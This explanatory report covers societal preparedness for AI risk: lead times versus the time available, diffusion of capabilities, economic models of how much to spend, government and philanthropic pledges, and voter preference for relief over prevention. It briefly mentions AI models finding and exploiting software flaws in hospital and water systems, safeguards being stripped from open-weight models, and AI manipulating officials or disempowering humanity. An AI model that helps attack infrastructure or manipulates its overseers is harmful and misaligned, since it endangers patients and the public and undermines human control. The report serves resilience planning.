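# Why Societies Underprepare for AI Risk, and How to Estimate the Time Before the Next Disruptive Advance

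## What is defensive preparedness against AI risk, and why does timing matter?

Defensive preparedness against AI risk consists of measures paid for before AI causes harm, to reduce the damage it does. Examples include replacing insecure computers in hospitals and keeping spare capacity for making vaccines. Relief spending, by contrast, goes to victims and rebuilding after a disaster. The ideas come mostly from disaster planning, public health and computer security. AI adds the difficulty that the dangers can change faster than the defences.

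For example, in April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer code. According to Fortune (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave only a small group of large technology companies access, hoping defenders would use the time to strengthen their systems.

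Modern programs can be repaired quickly. After an AI model found flaws in Java, a programming language that banks, airlines and hospitals depend on, its owner Oracle issued a critical patch and urged customers to install it (TechSpot, *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks*, 2026). But hospitals also run old platforms that will never get a patch, according to Glynn Stanton, chief information officer of Yale New Haven Health (Becker's Hospital Review, *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*). *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026) gives two reasons: regulators or makers often certify medical and industrial equipment to run only with a fixed set of software, and some equipment stays in use after its maker stops supporting it. In 2017 the WannaCry worm badly disrupted Britain's National Health Service, partly because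 a sizeable minority of its machines still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported.

Water utilities are in a similar position. Researchers found security flaws across US water equipment, and 42% of those flaws have no fix (Udinmwen, 2026, *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*). Hundreds of industrial controllers are exposed to the internet, and contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realising. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude helped work out attack strategies against the type of controller these utilities use. A utility has to find the vulnerable equipment, budget for a replacement, buy it and install it while the water keeps running, which takes many months at best.

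### Prevention, response and resilience

A government or company can try to prevent a dangerous AI system from being built or released, or it can respond to an incident under way, for instance by cutting off an attacker. It can also make society more resilient, which means better able to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Preparedness consists of the measures people take in advance in the hope of building that resilience.

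*Building global resilience to AI risks*, a report by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, compares preparing for AI risk to fire safety. Safety rules make a fire less likely, but a sensible owner also has smoke alarms, extinguishers and an evacuation plan in case the rules fail. The report finds that a large share of the money and attention in AI safety goes to prevention. It uses a narrower idea of resilience than usual, concerned mainly with stopping a dangerous AI system from disempowering humanity altogether, so the measures it lists include shutdown mechanisms and training officials to resist manipulation by an AI.

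In practice, the categories overlap. An emergency team responds during an incident, but someone has to hire and train it beforehand, so much of response is also preparedness.

### Where a defence can break the chain

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact scheme, which traces a harm through five steps: developers create a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, that use leads to an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to a wider impact. For example, a criminal might have an AI model write personalised emails to trick a company's staff. Sending the emails is the use. The initial harm occurs if the criminal gets into the company's files, and the impact is whatever follows, such as a foreign state building a weapon from stolen designs.

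"Capability-modifying" measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or releasing it in stages, act on the first two steps. Adaptation covers measures that act on the later steps, which reduce the expected damage while taking as given what AI can do and who has it. Climate policy has the same division, between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

Adaptation measures avoid, defend against or remedy a harmful use, depending on which of the last three steps they interrupt. Bernardi and colleagues worked through attacks on critical infrastructure but not a biological case. The biological examples below draw on measures listed in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and by other writers on AI policy.

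| Kind of measure | Cyber example | Biological example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid: make the harmful use harder or costlier | International agreements to track and prosecute people who attack infrastructure | Screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that an attacker cannot simply buy a dangerous sequence |
| Defend: stop the use from succeeding | Using AI to find and patch flaws before an attacker exploits them | Protective equipment that keeps exposed people from becoming infected |
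| Remedy: limit what follows from the initial harm | Backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting the grid | Stockpiled antibiotics to treat the first victims and limit deaths |

The boundaries depend on which event the analyst picks as the initial harm. If it is the first cluster of infections, a vaccine given before the cluster is a defence, and the same vaccine given afterwards is a remedy. The label itself matters little. The scheme is useful because it prompts planners to ask what happens if the previous step fails. Bernardi and colleagues offer it as an aid to brainstorming and don't claim that any particular measure in it works.

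Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands can be enough. First, training a model to a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Second, safeguards fail because users find ways around them and some developers leave them out. Third, restrictions also limit good uses. A model without knowledge of virology, for example, is less helpful to someone studying a disease.

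Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think heavy restrictions on AI companies would be costly, intrusive and easily eroded, and they would focus on resilience instead. They are also less worried about the danger. Automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years, and they have mainly helped defenders. That history is less reassuring for a hospital with a medical scanner that can't be patched than for a company with engineers who can fix what the tools find. Kapoor and Narayanan list hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended.

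### How a dangerous capability arrives and spreads

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so which models qualify changes as new ones are released. Developers usually run frontier models on servers they control, so they can watch for misuse or withdraw access. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its parameters (the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour) are public. Nobody can recall it after release, and a small team can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

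Progress at the frontier of AI may be smooth or sudden. A capability jump is a rise in what AI can do that is large compared with the preceding trend. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A jump would appear as a point well above the trend line. Defenders, however, are concerned with disruptive advances, which make a serious harm possible for the first time or greatly reduce the resources needed to cause it. A disruptive advance can come from a jump or from steady progress that passes a threshold.

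The capability then spreads. The diffusion lag is the measured time between a capability appearing in a frontier model and in an open-weight model. Recent estimates put this lag at months. Health-ISAC, which shares threat information within the health sector, projected in its warning *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* that Chinese firms would match Mythos within six to twelve months.

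Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, offers defenders a way to think about this interval in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that the frontier of AI capability gets more expensive to reach, while any fixed level gets cheaper once somebody has reached it, including the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Restricting such a capability permanently would therefore mean policing ever smaller machines and ever more people.

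Toner proposes using the delay instead. Her adaptation buffer is the period between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it is widely available. The buffer can be longer than the diffusion lag, because people may foresee a capability before a frontier model has it. Temporarily delaying release or forecasting better can therefore lengthen it. Toner thought, for example, that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its own models as on the cusp of that ability.

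Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer. Several threats might also arrive at once. She writes that she does not like our chances if progress is very fast.

### Lead time and time available

A defensive measure protects fully only if its lead time is shorter than the time available. Lead time is how long the measure takes to go from decision to working protection. Time available is how long it will be from now until the harm it guards against becomes feasible for those who would cause it.

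Suppose a hypothetical hospital needs eighteen months to replace the computers that run its scanners, and in ten months criminals will have a free AI model that can break into the old ones. If the hospital orders replacements today, it will be exposed for eight months, but if it spends a year discussing them first, it will be exposed for twenty. The late replacements would still be worth having because they would protect the hospital once they work, but they would not protect patients during those twenty months.

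This is why stopgaps matter. Lee recommends putting old machines on a private section of the network that only a few authorised devices can reach, behind a firewall that inspects traffic and blocks known attacks. He still considers a proper patch the best option. He is sceptical of disconnecting machines completely, because staff and contractors set up temporary connections that often become permanent. If a partial defence can be ready in time, a hospital might do well to adopt it first and the full one later.

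The time available to prepare also depends on the attacker. A state that can build or steal a frontier model does not have to wait for an open-weight one, but an extortionist with a laptop probably does. A hospital could therefore still have time to prepare for attacks by extortionists even if it is already late in preparing for attacks by states.

Underinvestment can therefore mean spending too little or spending too late. A country that protects only a tenth of its hospitals has spent too little, even if it does so well before the danger arrives. If it pays to protect all of them but starts after the capability is in circulation, the protection comes too late. Extra money does not always make up for a late start, because it can hire more installers but may do little to shorten a safety certification or a vaccine trial.

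Long lead times make it easy to start late. *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes the quantum computers that may one day break today's encryption as a risk that is easy to put off but "demands a long runway to address". There has been some movement on AI and hospitals. In October 2026, the US national cyber director launched a six-month pilot, limited to South Carolina, that connects rural hospitals with technology firms for free security services (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*). The pilot began about six months after the Mythos announcement, roughly when the earliest of Health-ISAC's projected matches would have been due.

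Starting as early as possible is not always right, though. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Some would rather wait for a warning shot, a limited disaster or near miss that shows a larger danger is real. Waiting shows where to spend, but it uses up the time available without shortening the time needed to prepare.

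### The state of resilience work

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues, whose assessment drew on more than 100 experts, judged that efforts to build resilience to AI were "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. For most measures, there is little concrete evidence that they work against harms involving AI, and the case for them is based largely on experience with natural disasters, public health and other technological failures.

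That experience shows the risk of protecting one system at a time. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. A hospital with secure computers would similarly struggle to operate if its water utility failed.

AI can strengthen defences by finding flaws early or speeding up work on medical treatments, but the same tools may help attackers. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reported on AI that uncovered flaws across internet-connected devices. Whoever runs such a search first gets a head start, but defenders benefit from it only once they repair the flaws. Bengio and colleagues consider the balance between attack and defence uncertain, and cite one study in which attackers already have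 the advantage in biology.

They also find a funding gap, with known spending on resilience small compared with both investment in AI and the possible scale of the risks. This is partly because resilience is largely a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they pay, so each has a reason to let others pay.

The shortfall is hard to measure. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring countries on how vulnerable they are, how well they could cope with a shock and how well they could adapt over the longer term, using indicators such as how quickly organisations install patches and how large medical stockpiles are. The paper applies the framework to Australia using public data and finds specific weaknesses, including in stockpiling for health emergencies and basic security practice in government. However, it found no cybersecurity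 index with usable detail, and it was hard to judge whether Australia's resilience was adequate without an agreed standard or comparable scores for other countries.

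## How much would be worth spending, and how much is spent?

To judge whether spending on AI resilience is too low, we need some idea of how much would be worth spending. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) gives a detailed estimate for the United States in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* He considers only the danger that AI causes human extinction, and in his main results he counts only people alive today.

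Jones starts with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity while trying to avoid it. Many AI experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI is at least as large as the mortality risk from Covid. In one survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% of GDP was the right amount to lose to Covid, so he uses the comparison only to motivate a proper calculation.

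The calculation uses the value of a statistical life, the amount policymakers use to value small reductions in many people's risk of death. US agencies set it at about $10 million. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over ten to twenty years, that is very roughly 5% to 10% of income a year. But this is the most people would pay to eliminate the risk entirely, and how much they should spend depends on how much of the risk money can remove.

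### Consumption now against survival later

In Jones's model, a typical person has an income y. The person spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of a period of several years, extinction happens with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If it doesn't happen, the person enjoys the rest of a life worth V. The person chooses x to make this total as large as possible:

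u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction that comes from consumption and β discounts the future slightly. At the best choice of x, moving one more dollar from consumption to safety makes no difference to the total:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. As long as the right side is larger, the person should spend more on safety.

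Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) turns this into a formula for s, the share of income to spend on reducing the risk:

s / (1 − s) = elasticity of risk to spending × risk × value of remaining life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum, meaning that 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its current level. He takes the risk to be 1%. The value of remaining life is $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 per person per year. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so s is also about 1.8% of GDP. In an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) put 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year, which would make 1.8% about $560 billion.

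### The baseline and its variations

The quick calculation treats the elasticity as fixed. The full model replaces it with a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and this removable part shrinks towards zero as total spending Nx grows, at a rate set by α. In the baseline, the danger arrives after ten years, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

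Jones then changes the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption changed from the baseline | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year | Extinction risk left, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
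| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Because the right values are so uncertain, he also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, letting the risk vary between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

The optimal amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar does more good as consumption. As an approximate test, Jones multiplies the effectiveness of spending (0.5 in the baseline) by the number of years (10) and by the value of removing all the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). Spending is worthwhile if the result exceeds 1, and the baseline gives 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the optimum would be zero. The optimum would also be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

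### How far the numbers can be trusted

The baseline result, that spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years is optimal, fails a simple check. That spending would cost about 1.6 years of GDP, or $135,000 per person. It would reduce each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, or about a quarter of the cost.

The March 2025 draft seems to miscount time in its test for zero spending. The test multiplies the benefit by ten because the spending lasts ten years, but the cost lasts ten years too. Without that factor of ten, the baseline gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so a dollar of mitigation buys about 30 cents' worth of safety and the optimal spending is zero. The average over the random runs would also be far lower. In the quick calculation, 1.8% of a year's GDP becomes the total for the decade, or about 0.18% a year, which would still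 be some $56 billion annually.

The quick calculation and the corrected baseline give very different results because they rest on different assumptions about how much the first dollars reduce risk. A fixed elasticity of 0.01 makes the first dollars very effective, as they would be if cheap, obvious measures were still unfunded. The baseline curve makes them much less effective, since eliminating a quarter of a percentage point of risk takes about $31 trillion. Jones has no measurements to support either assumption. He chose round numbers and varied them widely, which is reasonable without data, but it means the model can only estimate how much to spend if spending works, not whether it works.

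Some economists doubt that money is the main constraint. Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, a reply written after he heard Jones present the paper, argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from a superintelligent AI is to slow AI development dramatically. He thinks this won't happen because AI is too valuable. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York argues in his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, so it is hard to treat mitigation as a separate expense. If they are right, much of what people give up to reduce the risk would be the benefits of AI, which would not appear in any safety budget.

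This objection is weaker against preparedness. A hospital can replace its old computers whether or not anybody slows AI down. Gans himself wants more attention given to people who use AI to do harm, a danger he expects well before a superintelligence that might turn on humanity.

The right budget for preparedness could be lower or higher than Jones's figure. That figure covers everything that might reduce the risk of extinction, including research on making AI systems safe and controls on who can use them, so preparedness would get only part of it. But the model leaves out the benefit of preventing smaller disasters, such as an attack that shuts hospitals for a month, and most preparedness measures guard against that kind of harm.

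### What governments pay to avoid extinction

The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger, but she is less sure about his use of the $10 million figure. Agencies apply it to matters like car and aeroplane safety, where a few people die and everyone else survives. To use it for extinction, Jones has to assume that everyone dying is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Someone who cares about humanity's future would think extinction is worse than that, while some philosophers doubt that it is bad in itself.

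Chevalier uses government spending on asteroid defence as evidence. The United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. In 2022 NASA's DART mission showed that a spacecraft could change an asteroid's path. Chevalier guesses that the programme has halved the risk of an asteroid devastating the country, a reduction of about 12 in a million over ten years. In a population of 340 million, that means about 4,000 fewer expected deaths. She puts the total cost at a generous $3 billion, or around $750,000 per expected death avoided. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million at which Jones values a life ten years from now.

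If she's right about the halving, the United States could have justified spending several times as much on asteroid defence. So the low figure may reflect underinvestment rather than how much Americans value surviving. Sixty percent of them told the Pew Research Center in 2023 that asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority. Chevalier suggests that people may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and thinks this will be worse for AI, where experts disagree about the probability itself. Astronomers could also measure how far DART moved its target, an advantage that AI safety lacks.

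### Why catastrophes cannot be valued one at a time

Jones asks how much to spend on reducing AI risk as though it were the only large danger. He notes that other risks could be added and expects them to make little difference as long as they are small. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this approach can go wrong when the sums are large, because a project to prevent one catastrophe can be worth its cost when considered alone but may not be once a country is already paying to prevent another.

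In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at that date. They measure welfare at each date as −1 divided by consumption, so that losses hurt more as people get poorer, and add the two values together. By this measure, people would give up as much as 40% of consumption to prevent one catastrophe, so preventing either one looks worthwhile.

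If the country does nothing, consumption is 1 today and 0.25 later, and welfare is −5. If it prevents one catastrophe, consumption is 0.65 today and 0.325 later, and welfare is −4.62. If it prevents both, consumption is about 0.42 at both dates, and welfare is −4.73. The country does best by preventing exactly one, even though the two projects are identical. Paying for the first project leaves people poorer today, so a further sacrifice hurts more. It also makes their future better, so improving that future further matters less.

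Starting with the worst danger can also be a mistake. In another of their examples, a country facing three catastrophes should prevent the first if it can prevent only one. If it can prevent more than one, it should prevent the second and third and accept the risk of the first, because preventing those two together gives more protection for the cost.

Other dangers can also strengthen the case for a project. In the two-catastrophe example, people would pay 33% to prevent a catastrophe if it were the only one, and 40% if the other were also coming. They expect the other catastrophe to make them poorer, so a further loss would hurt them more.

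Martin and Pindyck apply their method to seven real dangers, using rough numbers that they call speculative. They estimate that people would give up 15.9% of consumption to prevent "mega-viruses", 4.7% to prevent bioterrorism and 4.8% to prevent a climate catastrophe. The separate figures for all seven add up to about 46%, but people would give up only 34% to prevent them all. With moderate aversion to risk, it is best to prevent five of the seven and accept earthquakes and the climate catastrophe. With stronger aversion, it is worth preventing the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

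AI was not on their list. A government that spent anything like 15.8% of GDP on AI risk would have to weigh that against pandemics and everything else it might prevent. This problem mostly disappears when projects are small and few, because they barely change how rich people are, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. Today's budgets for AI resilience are certainly small enough for that.

When a single policy would prevent two catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck treat them as one catastrophe with a combined risk, which matters even for small budgets. For example, faster vaccine production would help against both a natural pandemic and a pathogen designed with AI. Counting only the AI case would undervalue it, and counting the full benefit under both AI and public health would overvalue it.

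### What governments and donors have pledged

The British government announced a package of AI spending in October 2026, a few days before its annual Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four items under AI security that total £415 million.

| Item | Government money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | £100 million for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
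| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI models and researching their risks |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to improve cyber defences, including £25 million for British innovators |

The larger figure in the headline of Stan (2026), *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, is for the whole AI package, which also includes support for industry, such as £60 million more for a fund that invests in British AI companies. The £130 million for cyber defence is the sum of the last two items in the table. Even the £415 million covers more than preparedness, because the AI Security Institute mainly studies the models themselves. The other three items total £295 million.

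The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) put the new laboratory's backing at "up to £300mn". The Treasury says that £100 million of this is government money and that OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits are useful to a laboratory that runs on AI, but they can't pay for technicians or vaccine doses. They may also cost the companies much less than their face value.

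The AI Security Institute's money appears to be new. A year earlier, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) had planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30 to continue its existing work. An additional £120 million would double that annual budget for two years or raise it by half for four. It is less clear whether the money for the biosecurity laboratory and the vulnerability centre is new, because public bodies already watch for disease outbreaks and look for security flaws, and a new centre may partly take over work the government was already funding.

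Governments can also spend new money through existing institutions. In April 2026, the UK Government (2026) promised a further £90 million over three years for cyber resilience, through schemes that DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre already ran. Because these schemes already have staff and applicants, they may protect small businesses sooner than a Cyber Shield would.

At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, £415 million is about $560 million. Britain's GDP is roughly £3 trillion, so spending the whole amount in one year would come to 0.014% of GDP. Even the corrected version of Jones's quick calculation, 0.18% a year, is 13 times as large. The £415 million was a pledge when the Treasury announced it, and it will protect people only after departments have paid it out and the work is done.

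The largest philanthropic pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company OpenAI. *Resilience in the age of AI*, by Wojciech Zaremba, reports that the foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion over the next year and $25 billion in the years ahead. However, the $1 billion covers several programmes, and the $25 billion includes work on curing diseases. The amount set aside solely for what the foundation calls AI resilience is more than $130 million, in grants it was still finalising when Zaremba wrote.

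The foundation also uses the word "resilience" broadly. Its programme covers protection against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, but also the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Research on how chatbots affect teenagers won't help a water utility withstand an attack, though it may well be worth funding.

Chevalier wrote in September 2025 that Congress and the president had kept up planetary defence spending in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk, but she gave no amounts. Even exact budget figures would leave out donated help, such as the free services in the South Carolina hospital pilot.

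A complete total would include spending by other foundations and by the safety teams inside AI companies. Some of that spending would count as preparedness, but much of it goes to prevention.

Lashkari puts investment in AI itself at about 1% of US GDP, which would be around $310 billion a year. That is about $2,400 for every dollar of the OpenAI Foundation's planned resilience grants.

### What the gap proves

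Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Neither his model alone nor the comparison with investment in AI establishes this. When the years are counted consistently, the optimal spending in the model's baseline is zero. Companies build data centres because they expect to sell what runs on them, and there is no reason for the cost of protecting hospitals to be any particular fraction of that investment.

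A small budget shows underinvestment only if the next dollar would buy enough protection, and we can use the value of a statistical life to judge how much is enough. At $10 million per life, the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million would be worth spending if it could be expected to save 13 lives. The lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion on this measure, so $130 million would also be worth spending if it reduced the risk of extinction by as little as one in 26 million.

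Such a low bar may make the case for spending more look easier than it is. Nobody can measure a change of one in 26 million in the risk of extinction, or even tell whether a grant raised or lowered the risk. For example, a tool that finds software flaws might help attackers more than defenders. Anyone who funds work on extinction risk at this scale is relying on judgement about how the work would help, and can't yet use data to refute people who disagree.

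The evidence is better for smaller harms. A health department can count how many hospitals lost the use of their computers in an attack, and for how long, and compare hospitals that had replaced their old machines with those that hadn't. A vaccine programme can report how many doses it could make in its first hundred days. Suppose an upgrade costs $50 million and such records suggest that it would save ten lives. If we value each life at $10 million, the upgrade is worth buying regardless of what we believe about superintelligence.

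Past returns are only a rough guide to what more money would achieve. By one well-known estimate, each dollar the United States spent on disaster preparedness saved about $15, but that figure covers earlier programmes against natural disasters. Suppose a water utility has money for a hundred new controllers this year but only enough engineers to install forty. Doubling its equipment budget would protect nobody sooner, even if that budget looked tiny next to the damage an attack could do. The extra money would be better spent on training engineers. Britain's vulnerability centre could have the same problem if it finds flaws faster than hospitals and utilities can repair them. The next million pounds would then do more good in their repair budgets than in the centre's.

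## Why do voters and governments pay for relief more readily than for preparation?

Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief after natural disasters and $195 million a year on preparing for them. Spending on preparation fell from 28 cents for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election to five cents before the 2004 election, and most of that five cents went to fire departments through a programme aimed largely at terrorism.

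These figures come from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), the best-known attempt to find out whether voters are to blame. It concludes that they are, because preparation is better value but "voters seem interested only in the cure". Later researchers asked voters directly and got a different answer.

### What elections reward

Healy and Malhotra matched three sets of records for about 3,100 US counties: presidential votes from 1988 to 2004, disaster damage to property and crops, and federal spending in the three years before each election. They sorted the spending by programme. Payments to farmers for lost crops counted as relief, for example, while flood control and earthquake planning counted as preparedness. They then estimated this equation:

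vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share

The vote share is the percentage of a county's vote that went to the president's party. Damage and spending enter as ln(dollars per person + 1), which stops a few huge sums from dominating the result. The county effect accounts for anything constant about a place, such as lying on a flood plain, and the year effect accounts for national swings. The equation therefore compares each county with itself, to test whether the president's party did better than usual there after spending was higher than usual.

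An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the incumbent party's vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. For preparedness spending, the estimate was slightly below zero and statistically indistinguishable from it. The margin of error allows for a small reward, but at most about a seventh of the estimated reward for the same increase in relief.

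Healy and Malhotra also separated payments to individuals from spending that benefits a whole area. The table uses their estimates to show the effect of raising each kind of spending from $1 to $10 per person.

| Kind of spending | Change in vote share, percentage points | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Relief paid to individuals | +0.89 | Yes |
| Collective relief, such as clearing debris | −0.09 | No |
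| Collective preparedness, such as flood control | −0.17 | No |
| Preparedness paid to individuals | −0.22 | No |

So voters rewarded payments to individuals, but clearing debris won the president's party no more votes than flood control did. We can conclude little from the last row, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals.

The result is weaker because this money was not distributed at random. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party received more relief, about 1.8% more for each percentage point of the vote. Controlling for the previous vote reduces this problem but may not remove it. Preparedness spending, excluding fire department grants, also never exceeded $1.59 per person over three years, so voters may have had little to notice. Healy and Malhotra found no sign that larger projects earned more votes, but they did not measure news coverage.

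One programme suggests that visible preparation can win votes. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and worked directly with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9% higher in participating counties than elsewhere. FEMA chose the communities, so something else about them could explain the difference. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck near Seattle. The programme reportedly helped to limit the damage.

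### How a dollar came to be worth $15

The estimate that $1 of preparedness averts about $15 of damage comes from a separate calculation in the same paper. Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with the preparedness money it had received over the previous two election cycles, allowing for relief spending and earlier damage. When preparedness spending was 1% higher, damage in the next cycle was 0.105% lower.

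Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so a fall of 0.105% is worth $49.4 million. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so an extra 1% costs $6.7 million. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of damage averted in a single cycle per extra dollar spent.

A levee goes on working after the next election, so they added up the later cycles too. They assumed that protection wears out by 6% a year and that money loses 4% of its value for each year people wait for it. Together these shrink the benefit by a factor of about 1.48 every four years:

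7.37/1.48 + 7.37/1.48² + 7.37/1.48³ + … = 7.37/0.48 ≈ $15

The result is imprecise because the 0.105 has a standard error of 0.042, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about $3 to $27. Even $3 would make preparedness a good investment. But the figure is an average over projects that the government chose to fund. If officials fund the most urgent projects first, as Healy and Malhotra point out, the next dollar will achieve less than the average one.

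The figure is a poor guide to other hazards, so multiplying an AI resilience budget by 15 would not give a reliable estimate of its benefit. When Healy and Malhotra looked separately at spending meant to improve the response to a disaster, such as training firefighters, they found no sign that it reduced damage beyond what other preparedness achieved. They concluded that the other kinds of project accounted for the reduction in damage. Training may still save lives, which their damage figures leave out. Many proposals for AI resilience, such as emergency teams and drills for restarting the grid, resemble this training more than they resemble a levee. Rivers also tend to flood the same places, and decades of records show how often, whereas a criminal who finds one hospital well defended can try another.

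### What voters say they want

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Healy and Malhotra had instead inferred what voters want from how they voted. Nicholas Short, a political scientist, gives this as a reason why his results differ from theirs in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

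The survey then described a governor running for re-election. Each respondent rated four versions of the governor, covering every combination of raising or not raising spending on prevention and relief. In the survey's description, any extra money came from higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Raising prevention spending won the governor 3.3 times as much support as raising relief spending. The share of respondents who would "definitely vote for" the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

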